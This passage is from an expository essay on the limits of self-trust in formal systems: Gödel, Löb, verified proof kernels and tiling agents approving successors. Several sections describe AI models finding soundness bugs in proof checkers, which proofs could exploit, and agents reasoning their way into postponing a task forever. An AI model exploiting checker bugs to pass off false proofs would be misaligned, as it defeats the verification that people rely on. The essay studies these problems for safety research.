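3. Let F′ be F with the added statement "I am F". This statement is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and I can see that it is.
5. F′ cannot prove this sentence. But F′ has everything I have used: my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F.
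6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Penrose blames the contradiction on the supposition that I am F, whereas Chalmers blames step 2. Chalmers adapts Löb's result, at Daryl McCullough's suggestion, to show that a reasoner who is certain of being consistent runs into a contradiction even without the supposition that the reasoner is a formal system. A reasoner who is certain of being sound is also certain of being consistent, so the argument applies to certainty about soundness too.

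Let B(S) mean "I believe S". Chalmers assumes that belief satisfies the counterparts of C1, C2 and C3: if I can assert something, I can assert that I believe it; I know that I can draw simple inferences; and I know that whenever I believe something, I believe that I believe it. I can also do ordinary arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that I can prove equivalent to "I do not believe G". I then reason as follows:

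1. If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it. From the equivalence, I would also believe that I do not. So I would believe a contradiction.
2. I am certain that I don't believe any contradiction. So I do not believe G.
3. But that is equivalent to G, so G is true.
4. I have just proved G, so I believe it. By step 1, I believe a contradiction.

This is Gödel's second theorem with belief in place of provability. It doesn't require that a machine could list the reasoner's beliefs, so it would also apply to a mind that no computer could imitate. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt. The assumptions are unrealistic for people, who often fail to notice what follows from their beliefs, but Penrose's argument is also about an idealised mathematician.

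Penrose (1996) replied that trusting oneself leads to a contradiction only if one may assert sentences of every kind. A system could instead assert every true sentence of the form "this computation never halts" and nothing else. It may recognise, without asserting it, that all its assertions are true. It never asserts Chalmers's G, because G does not have the permitted form. Such a system is consistent, but Penrose acknowledges that it is not a computer, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

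The restriction does not protect a computer program that knows its own text. Consider the claim "this program never makes a false assertion of the permitted form". A search for a counterexample would list the program's assertions and run the computations they mention, stopping if any of them halts. The claim is true exactly if this search never halts, so it also has the permitted form. Gödel's argument would therefore apply again to a program that asserted this claim about itself.

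Penrose would regard this as support, since he aims to show that computers cannot have the self-knowledge that mathematicians have. He also stresses that the mathematician only has to consider the possibility of being F, not know it. But if a machine that really is F follows the same steps, it concludes "I am not F", which is false, so it is unsound. A mathematician who reaches this conclusion has therefore shown only that *either they are not F or their reasoning is unsound*. To exclude the second possibility, they would have to rely on the certainty that Chalmers disputes.

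*A machine that knows its own code* (2013) describes two possibilities for a machine that knows only truths. It can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, without knowing which, or it can know exactly which machine it is, without knowing that it is truthful. William Reinhardt showed that it cannot know both that it is truthful and which machine it is. He also conjectured that the first possibility was consistent, and Timothy Carlson proved it. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) constructs a machine of the second kind, using Kleene's theorem to find a program whose axioms include a statement of its own code number.

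Carlson's machine knows that it is truthful, and no contradiction follows. This seems to conflict with Chalmers's argument, but the two treat knowledge and belief differently. Chalmers treats "I believe" as a property of the codes of sentences, so the diagonal lemma can produce G. Carlson attaches "I know that" directly to a sentence, like "not", so there is no property of codes to which the lemma could apply. If the machine also knows its own code, it can replace "I know that S" with "the program with this code produces S", which is a statement about codes. The lemma then applies, and the contradiction returns. Penrose's mathematician could therefore be a machine that knows it is sound, as long as it doesn't know its own code.

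## What can take the place of a proof of one's own soundness?

Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory such as PA can't prove its own reflection principle, which consists of all sentences of the form "if PA proves S, then S". But anyone who trusts PA can add these sentences as new axioms. If PA is sound, they are all true, so the enlarged theory is sound too. It proves that PA is consistent. It can't prove its own reflection principle, but that can be added as well, and so on. In 1939, Turing studied how much can be proved by repeating this step.

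### Ever stronger theories

In the simplest sequence, each stage adds only the statement that the previous stage is consistent. Stage 0 is PA, stage 1 is PA with the axiom "stage 0 is consistent", and so on. Stage ω, where ω is the first position after all the whole numbers, combines all of these, and stage ω + 1 adds the axiom "stage ω is consistent".

Turing considered sentences stating that every whole number passes some test that a program can carry out. Fermat's Last Theorem has this form, and so does the consistency of a theory. Turing proved that for any true sentence of this form, one can describe the stages so that stage ω + 1 proves it. The proof at that stage depends mostly on how the stages are described, so the result gets less mathematics out of trust in PA than it seems to.

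To state that a theory is consistent, one needs a description of its axioms, such as a program that lists them. Many programs produce the same list. One such program for PA prints its axioms and, before each one, tests another combination of numbers as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. If it finds a counterexample, it prints 0 = 1 as an axiom. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so the program prints exactly the axioms of PA. But the sentence "the axioms that this program prints are consistent" implies Fermat's Last Theorem, because a counterexample would put a contradiction on the list. Adding that sentence to PA therefore gives a very short proof of the theorem. Yet nobody could know that the program prints only the axioms of PA without already knowing the theorem.

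Turing's stages may add only consistency statements, so the proof builds the test for a counterexample into the program that names the stages making up stage ω. The program names stages 0, 1, 2 and so on as long as it finds no counterexample, but would name stage ω + 1 if it found one. Stage ω would then contain the statement of its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 has the axiom that stage ω is consistent, so it proves that there is no counterexample.

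Turing saw the problem, remarking that in such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, "the truth of the theorem would really be assumed" (quoted in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, 2021). Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger add in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that no single description of the stages works for every sentence. If one did, a program could list all true sentences of the form "program P never stops", which would solve the halting problem.

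Turing also conjectured that adding reflection principles instead of consistency statements would reach every true sentence of arithmetic, including those that no program can test case by case. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman refuted this for the ordinary reflection principle but proved it for a stronger form, uniform reflection, the principle that for every number x, if the theory proves φ(x), then φ(x). Goodstein's theorem, which states that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, illustrates the difference. For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, and PA can also prove that it has a proof for each of them. With uniform reflection added, the general theorem follows, which PA alone does not prove.

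Feferman's original proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov and colleagues give a shorter one that also makes the hidden information easier to find. For any sentence S of arithmetic, they construct a program that orders whole numbers so that S is true exactly when the order contains no infinite descending sequence. Adding reflection step by step makes sense only along orders without such a sequence. Doing so along this order yields a proof of S, but knowing that the order is suitable requires knowing that S is true.

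Turing hoped to measure the depth of a theorem by the number of steps needed to prove it. This fails if all descriptions are allowed, because Feferman's construction can prove any truth within the same fixed limit on the number of steps. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) reports that Turing suggested allowing only a few carefully selected descriptions. Logicians have since used "natural" descriptions to measure the strength of PA and other theories, but which descriptions count as natural is still a matter of judgement.

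The sequence, when it follows natural descriptions, gives someone who trusts PA good reasons to accept theories stronger than PA. It doesn't help someone who doubts PA, because each stage proves the previous stage's consistency in one line, by citing the axiom that states it.

### A weaker theory that asserts its own consistency

The logician Dan Willard instead looked for theories too weak for Gödel's second theorem to apply. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) describes theories with an axiom that states their own consistency. The axiom comes from a construction like the diagonal lemma and states roughly that no proof from these axioms, including this one, ends in a contradiction. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, because the enlarged theory proves its own consistency and is strong enough for Gödel's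 theorem to apply. Willard showed that some weaker theories remain consistent with such an axiom added.

These theories give up the claim that certain calculations always have a result. They can express 3 × 4 = 12, but they don't prove that any two numbers have a product. This could matter to Gödel's argument, which uses the fact that two proofs can be joined to make a longer one. In the character code in which "yes" becomes 121101115, joining "ye" and "s" means multiplying 121101 by 1,000 and adding 115. A theory that doesn't prove that every product exists has no general guarantee that the longer proof exists.

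How much arithmetic a theory can prove while also proving its own consistency depends on which method of proof the consistency statement covers. In an ordinary proof, any line can serve as a lemma for later ones. A semantic tableau uses no lemmas. It starts from the axioms and the negation of the sentence to be proved, and breaks them into parts until every branch contains a contradiction. Willard found theories that prove addition always has a result and also prove that no tableau leads from their axioms to a contradiction. Natural theories that prove multiplication always has a result cannot prove this about their own axioms. For ordinary proofs the limit is much lower. Pudlák, Solovay and others showed that a natural theory cannot prove its own consistency if it proves that x + 1 always exists, even if it doesn't prove that addition always has a result. Some theories that don't prove x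 + 1 always exists can prove their own consistency.

Both methods prove the same theorems, but turning an ordinary proof into a tableau can make it enormously longer, and a theory this weak doesn't prove that such long tableaux exist. So even with a proof of consistency for tableaux, the theory has no proof that combining its theorems in the ordinary way never leads to a contradiction.

A theory's proof of its own consistency is no evidence that it is consistent, and neither is an axiom stating that it is. The reason to believe Willard's axioms is Willard's proof that adding them doesn't introduce a contradiction, and that proof uses mathematics that the weak theories lack.

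### Consistency as a series of separate statements

PA expresses its consistency as one sentence, "for every x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) replaces this sentence with a series of statements, one for each number: "0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. If PA is consistent, it can prove each statement by checking the number. This argument assumes that PA is consistent, so it doesn't prove it. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) therefore requires a verification in PA that every statement in the series is provable.

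A selector proof provides this. It consists of a program, the selector, that turns any number n into a PA proof of the n-th statement, and a PA proof that the selector always succeeds. If n doesn't encode a valid proof in PA, the n-th statement is trivial. If n encodes a proof d, the selector builds this argument:

1. Find the most complex formula in d, where complexity is roughly the number of switches between "for every" and "there is".
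2. PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all formulas at once. Use the definition that covers every formula in d.
3. The axioms in d are true in this sense, and the rules lead only from true lines to true lines. So every line of d is true.
4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true, so it is not the last line of d.

PA thus proves "for every x, PA proves that x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". To remove the words "PA proves that", it would need a reflection principle it doesn't have. The selector can't avoid this by using only finitely many of PA's axioms. A lemma from Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) implies that if those were enough for all the selector's proofs, PA could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

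One can accept this mathematics and still question whether it amounts to a proof of consistency. Artemov argues that the single sentence is too strong. The axioms of PA are also true in structures that contain infinitely large "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in some of these structures such a "number" counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No actual proof has an infinitely large code, and the mathematician David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, was concerned only with actual proofs.

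But the series of statements is so weak that one can accept all of it and still assert that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This extended theory contains PA, so it proves every statement in Artemov's series and that the selector works. Artemov holds that the added axiom can only refer to an infinitely large "number", but nothing in the series expresses that. Artemov also notes that PA has a selector proof that Goodstein sequences reach 0. Mathematicians do not usually conclude from this that PA proves Goodstein's theorem, so it would be odd to apply a different standard to consistency.

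The definition of a selector proof also allows a trivial selector, which checks whether x encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves anything, so the selector derives the required statement from 0 = 1. PA can prove that this selector always succeeds, but it would succeed even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov excludes it by requiring that the selector come from a genuine argument for consistency. This takes informal judgement, but as Artemov replies, so does the standard approach, which has to exclude Rosser's definition of provability.

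Artemov also answers the objection that an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency anyway. He replies that the informal argument from truth is meant to convince us, and that formalizing it in PA only confirms that it uses nothing beyond PA. This is a good reply, but the argument depends on the induction axioms being true at every level of complexity, so anyone who doubts those axioms has no reason to accept it.

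In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire observed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of any theory that includes both PA and the single sentence stating PA's consistency. Gadsby shows that PA does have such proofs for infinitely many sound theories stronger than PA. Artemov concludes that the method removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The selector does show that any given finished proof doesn't end in 0 = 1, but reading the proof's last line shows the same thing. To approve all its future proofs at once, a system needs the general statement that no proof ends in 0 = 1, which PA still can't prove.

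### A small checker examined from outside

We can rely on proofs found by a huge, unreliable program if a small, trustworthy one checks them. HOL Light, a proof assistant used to verify hardware and mathematics, has a kernel of about 400 lines, and only the kernel can create an object that the rest of the system treats as a theorem. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison set out to verify the kernel with HOL Light itself.

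Gödel's second theorem implies that HOL Light's logic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Harrison therefore proved two related results. He used the full logic to prove the consistency of a weaker version that lacks the axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many basic objects. He also proved the full logic consistent by working in a stronger logic, which adds an axiom about large sets.

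To prove that a logic is consistent, Harrison interprets its expressions as sets and shows that everything it proves is true under this interpretation. Without the axiom of infinity, the interpretation needs only one basic object. Every collection the logic can describe is then finite, and they all fit into a single infinite set, which the full logic provides. With the axiom, the interpretation needs the set of whole numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL Light can't prove that there is a set large enough to hold all of these. Harrison therefore adds an axiom that such a set exists, which can be proved in ordinary set theory.

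Neither result concerns exactly the system used to prove it, but they cover most faults that programmers worry about. Almost all past bugs in this family of kernels came from mistakes in renaming variables. For example, suppose a function ignores its input x and returns a different variable, also named x but of another type. If the kernel changes the second variable's type to match the first without renaming either, the function will return its input instead. Such mistakes lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about the weaker system would reveal them.

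A bug in HOL Light could in principle have produced a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in this particular proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, a proof assistant with a similar logic but a different design. The verification left out some things, including the rules for definitions and the details of OCaml, the language the kernel is written in. Harrison knew of one weakness in OCaml, which let programs change a text string after creating it. This could get around the kernel's protection of theorems.

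Later work closed most of these gaps. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verification. Kumar (2016) describes this kernel and a CakeML compiler that has been proved correct, so the guarantee no longer stops at the source code. Candle, a prover modelled on HOL Light, extends it to the machine code that runs. The proofs still assume that there are enough sets to interpret the logic.

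In MetaCoq, a project on the proof assistant Coq, the developers divided the problem differently. They proved in Coq that a checker correctly implements Coq's rules, but assumed as an axiom that every computation those rules permit ends. Coq can't prove this about itself, because termination would imply Coq's consistency. They had good reason to concentrate on the program, because people had been finding about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel, while the theory had been stable.

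Lean's history also suggests that the code is the weaker point. Mario Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during that version's history. But Breitner recounts that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in the Lean 4 kernel and other checkers. He had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to, but the possibility made the need for a verified checker urgent.

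The July bug that allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture started a debate about how useful independent checkers are. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which the independent checker nanoda caught. The AI system was deliberately searching for bugs, so Paulson may still be right about errors that arise in normal use. But AI systems that can find bugs can also build proofs that exploit them, and nanoda would have stopped those proofs. Checkers offer less protection when they copy the kernel's code. The checker lean4lean also had the July bug because that part of it was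 translated from the official kernel.

The verified checker con-leche, written by Anthropic's Claude under Breitner's supervision, has a proof similar to Harrison's. The proof interprets Lean's expressions as sets and shows that whatever con-leche accepts has such an interpretation. It doesn't cover compiler faults, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's method. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

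The remaining assumption is about set theory. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements about numbers. Bresolin and Mamino showed that the two theories also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who trusts this set theory on such statements can therefore trust Lean's logic on them.

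### Accepting a proof without trusting its author

Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and its 17 million lines are far too many for anyone to read before deciding whether to believe it. The mathematicians who checked it didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, because each way in which the files could have been wrong had its own test. Sutherland and the Lean and Mathlib communities reported these results:

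| Possible fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem says something else | Two programs compared it with the definition in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library | Same statement |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | Lean listed the axioms behind the theorem | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Someone altered the library | A comparison of 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
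| The proof has a gap | Several checkers went through it | All that could process it accepted it |
| Hidden code interferes with the checker | The checkers read an exported file that contains no runnable code | Nothing for hidden code to act on |

The definition in Mathlib takes two lines and relies on a library that experts had examined before the proof existed. Other AI-written proofs are harder to assess on this point. The company Axiom Math proved a statement of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Xena, that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, which nobody was known to have checked carefully by mid-November. About 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, a mismatch that even a perfect proof checker would not detect.

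Checking the proof took far less effort than finding it. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five of the proof's modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

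Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers, using Alpöge's published files, and found no errors. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November, the guide had 265 pages and had reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, without proving any of them outright. So mathematicians knew the proof was correct well before they could explain why it works.

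These checks establish whether one proof is right, but they don't show that Claude's next proof will be right or that its unchecked answers are reliable. They would have been just as convincing if the proof had come from a system that was usually wrong.

### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

It would be strange to believe each theorem one proves in PA and yet refuse to say that what PA proves is true. The implicit commitment thesis holds that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to its reflection principle, even though the theory doesn't prove that principle.

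The logicians Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai, who defend a form of this thesis, derive it from two simpler principles, which *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) develops further. *Invariance* concerns two lists of axioms that have the same theorems. If a very weak theory can prove that they do, accepting either list brings the same commitments. *Reflection*, as they use the word, concerns a series of axioms φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. If a very weak theory can prove that a list contains all of these, anyone who accepts the list is committed to "for every x, φ(x)". For PA and a sentence S, the argument goes roughly like this:

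1. For each number n, PA proves "if n is the code of a PA proof of S, then S". If n is the code of such a proof, PA proves S. If it isn't, PA can check that it isn't.
2. Adding all these sentences to PA as axioms therefore yields no new theorems. By invariance, it also brings no new commitments.
3. The new list contains one such axiom for every n. By the other principle, anyone who accepts PA is committed to "for every n, if n is the code of a PA proof of S, then S". This is the reflection principle for S.

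The first step is a selector proof of the kind Artemov uses. The last step goes from the separate statements to the general one. PA can't take that step by itself, so the argument depends mostly on the principle that permits it.

The philosopher Walter Dean argues that one can coherently accept a theory without accepting its reflection principle. Some finitists, for example, accept only reasoning about finite objects and calculations with them, which primitive recursive arithmetic is often taken to capture. Adding uniform reflection to that theory yields every induction axiom of PA, including those for statements about all whole numbers. Finitists who accepted reflection would therefore be committed to reasoning that their position excludes. They can avoid this by rejecting the step from the separate statements to the general one.

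Dean's example suggests that what people are committed to depends on their reasons for accepting a theory. Someone who accepts PA because its axioms seem true of the whole numbers can hardly deny that its theorems are true. Someone who uses PA because it is convenient, or because they are unwilling to assume anything stronger, has no such commitment. Even when people do have this commitment, it is not evidence that the theory is sound. The logician Gottlob Frege was committed to the soundness of his system of logic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it in 1902.

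Another view is that trust in one's own reasoning needs no proof. Any argument for trusting that reasoning would already rely on it, so a reasoner who had to justify this trust first could never begin. The philosopher Crispin Wright argues that we have an "entitlement" to rely on certain assumptions without evidence for them, provided we have no good reason to doubt them. Willard makes a related point about motivation. He finds it hard to imagine how people could bring themselves to think without at least tentatively presuming that their thinking is consistent.

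An entitlement to trust PA would justify adding its reflection principle, but the resulting stronger theory doesn't prove its own reflection principle either, so each stage of Turing's sequence would need a further entitlement. Entitlements can also lapse. Lean's users could reasonably rely on its kernel until July 2026, when it accepted a proof of a falsehood, and again after the developers repaired it. Frege had been equally entitled to rely on his axioms, which had no such simple repair. Before the faults were discovered, nothing about the entitlement itself distinguished these cases from each other or from that of a sound system.

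## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

People may be entitled to rely on their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound. A machine that acts only on proofs can't do this, which becomes a problem when it considers building another machine like itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this case. Its tiling agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

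### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent has a goal G, a formal theory T, and one rule: take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. One available action is to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, which will then choose an action of its own. The first agent might try to justify this as follows:

1. The successor's program lets it take an action b only if T proves "b leads to G". T can prove this by examining the program.
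2. If T proves "b leads to G", then b leads to G.
3. The successor will take some action, and by steps 1 and 2 that action leads to G.
4. So building the successor leads to G.

Step 2 is T's own reflection principle for sentences of the form "b leads to G". By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for a particular b only if T already proves that b leads to G. To prove step 2 for every b, T would have to prove that every possible action leads to G, including pointless ones. The agent therefore can't approve the successor by this argument, a problem called the Löbian obstacle, although anyone who trusts the agent has the same reason to trust the successor.

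*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the obstacle for a more practical design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. To suggest another action, the component must supply a proof that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof fails. An observer who believes T's theorems can see that this agent never does worse than its default. The agent can't use the same reasoning about a successor of the same design. If it could, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that the successor's default is the worst of all its options.

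### Successors that no one can predict

An agent that could predict a more intelligent successor in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent needs step 2 because it can't work out which action such a successor will take and then try to prove directly that this action leads to G. Vingean reflection is reasoning about such a successor in general terms, without knowing what it will do.

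People already do this with machines. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them and, as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* puts it, had a well-justified belief that it was trying to win. In the argument above, the first agent likewise knows only that, whatever action the successor takes, T proves that the action leads to G.

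The obstacle also affects simpler kinds of trust. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines an assistant that reports having proved a sentence A in T. The agent can conclude that T proves A, but not that A is true, so it has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows that the proof will pass. An agent can't even rely on its own notes. *Vingean Reflection*, a report on open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent can conclude from the note that it once proved the statement, but it has to prove the statement again before using it.

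### Trust that runs out

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, and so on, as in Turing's sequence of ever stronger theories. T₁ proves that T₀'s theorems are true, so an agent that uses T₁ can take step 2 for a successor that uses T₀.

In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh successor uses T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, although successors are usually meant to be improvements.

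Starting with a stronger theory allows a longer chain of successors, but still a finite one. A theory that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀ or T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. But the first agent has to pick a number, and each later successor must use a lower one. Turing's sequence continues beyond this stage, but any descent through it ends after finitely many steps.

### Chains without end

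Surprisingly, there are endless chains in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted, at least on some statements. Here is a simple one. Let each theory Uₙ consist of set theory and a single extra axiom:

> If no number up to n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in U₀, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

A version of the diagonal lemma lets the axioms refer to one another in this way. Uₙ can check the numbers up to n, and if U₀ is consistent, the check finds nothing, so Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

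To see that U₀ is consistent, assume that set theory is sound and suppose that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in U₀. Let k be the smallest such number. The condition in Uₖ's axiom is then false, so the axiom adds nothing to set theory, and Uₖ is sound. That makes the axiom of Uₖ₋₁ true, so Uₖ₋₁ is sound as well. Repeating this step shows that U₀ is sound and so can't prove 0 = 1, which contradicts the supposition. The chain doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because no theory in it can prove that the check will find nothing for *every* n.

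If we know that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, we can trust it on statements of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. If Uₙ₊₁ proved such a statement but some number failed, Uₙ₊₁ could also prove the failure by running the test, and so would be inconsistent. In a world that a computer could simulate, "at no time does the AI destroy the world" has this form. Fallenstein and Soares report a chain of sound theories that trust one another on exactly such statements.

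They also show that the restriction allows more goals than one might expect. Suppose the agent maximises a weighted sum of rewards, each between 0 and 1, where later rewards have smaller weights and the weights add up to a finite number. At any time, the remaining weights limit how much future rewards can add to the total. If plan A is worse than plan B, then at some finite time A's total so far, plus the most it could still gain, is less than B's total so far. "A is at least as good as B" therefore means that no such time exists, so it too has the form "every number passes a test".

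### Postponing a task forever

A goal such as "someone presses the button eventually" doesn't have this form, because no finite amount of waiting refutes it. Trusting a successor on goals of this kind leads to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares describe how it might reason:

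1. If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have proved that a later version of me will press it.
2. I trust my later proofs, so in both cases someone presses the button.
3. So I can wait.

Every later version also concludes that a successor will press the button, so none of them ever does. This need not lead the agent to a contradiction, because at every moment a later version might still press it. The agent's theory can therefore be consistent and still prove something false, which is why Vingean reflection needs more than consistency.

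Marcello's waterfall, an endless chain in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft that is named after Herreshoff, fails in this way. A modified version, the consistency waterfall, avoids the problem by limiting trust in successors to statements of the restricted form. An agent that uses ordinary set theory also avoids it, because it can't prove that waiting is safe and so presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as set theory's solution to the paradox, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

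One can object that no real machine has an infinite future. With a deadline, the last agent has to press the button, and the agents before it are right to rely on that. Giving less weight to later rewards also solves the problem, because pressing the button now is then worth more than pressing it later. But even with a deadline, agents that trust one another this way may leave the task to the last moment, with no margin for error. The paradox is more useful as a test of proposed rules for self-trust than as a prediction about machines. Waiting forever obviously doesn't get the button pressed, so a rule that permits it is incomplete.

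### One theory for every agent in the chain

In the endless chains above, each agent needs a slightly different theory from the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other main proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets all the agents use the same theory T. Its language has an extra symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. In place of the full reflection principle, T has a weaker axiom for each statement P(κ):

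> If κ is above 0 and T proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose each agent acts only after proving that its action is safe for the next κ steps, and the successor acts one step after the first agent. From the axiom, the first agent can conclude only that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. If it can also prove that the step before the successor acts is safe, it has proved safety for all κ steps, as its rule requires. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the statement the first agent derives from the axiom is weaker than the one its successor proved.

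The new axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, provided the rest of T is sound. If κ is 0, they are trivially true, so all of T's theorems hold for κ = 0. If κ is 1, they are true because T's theorems hold for κ = 0, so T's theorems also hold for κ = 1. The same argument works for 2, 3 and so on. An action that T proves safe for κ steps is therefore safe for any number of steps.

The drawback is that the goal has to divide into separate requirements for each step, as safety does. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes an extension that replaces κ with the transfinite positions of Turing's sequence. The extension can handle the goal of eventually doing something when the agent may wait before choosing a deadline, but it still cannot handle some goals that have no deadline.

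| Design | Approves a successor? | Presses the button? | Can the successor use the same theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory with no addition | no | yes | no |
| Marcello's waterfall | yes | no | no |
| Consistency waterfall | yes | yes | no |
| Parametric polymorphism | yes | yes | yes |

The last column matters because even an agent that carries on unchanged has a successor, which is itself a moment later. According to *Vingean Reflection*, most proof-based agents with a strict safety rule would want to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future. A waterfall agent can avoid this only by rewriting itself every time it considers the matter.

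Parametric polymorphism still doesn't let an agent copy a decision. Suppose the agent sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action after a long calculation. The copy's proof holds for κ steps, but the agent can rely on it for only κ − 1, one fewer than it needs. A commenter on the workshop report thinks this limit is appropriate, because if agents could rely on each other's present decisions, each might act because the other did, without either having checked anything. The report therefore restricts the problem to copies that have decided independently.

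In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of the method in the proof assistant HOL4. Their tool turns a proof that "HOL proves P" into a proof of P, assuming there is a set large enough to interpret HOL's logic. Harrison had needed a similar assumption to prove HOL Light consistent. To cover chains of agents that replace themselves, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

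### Acting on what is only provable

Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The resulting system proves that each of its own theorems is assertible, and so affirms its own soundness in a weak sense. It omits the principle that everything assertible is true, because that principle would bring back the usual contradiction. Weaver instead lets the agent act on assertibility, so if a sentence A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too.

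The agent can now use its assistant's reports and its own notes. The rule also covers a case that simpler rules miss. Suppose the agent proves "either A is true or A is provable". Intuitively, A is true either way, but the agent can't prove from this that A is true or that A is provable. With the new predicate, both alternatives imply that A is assertible, so the agent may act.

This rule is safe only if the underlying theory is sound. Weaver's example is a consistent but unsound theory, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". When extended with the new predicate, this theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since 0 = 1 implies everything, it also proves that every sentence is assertible, so the rule permits any action that some sentence would justify. The agent therefore acts as if it had proved 0 = 1, although it never does.

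A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant that only reports theorems, because the first agent has to approve all the successor's decisions in advance. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by building only assistants. For successors that act, Weaver uses an infinite sequence of unspecified numbers, each one larger than the next, and gives each agent a rule based on its number. Ordinary whole numbers can't form such a sequence, since they would eventually fall below 0, but they can form any finite part of it, so assuming the sequence exists leads to no contradiction. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard one.

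### Does the Gödel machine meet the same obstacle?

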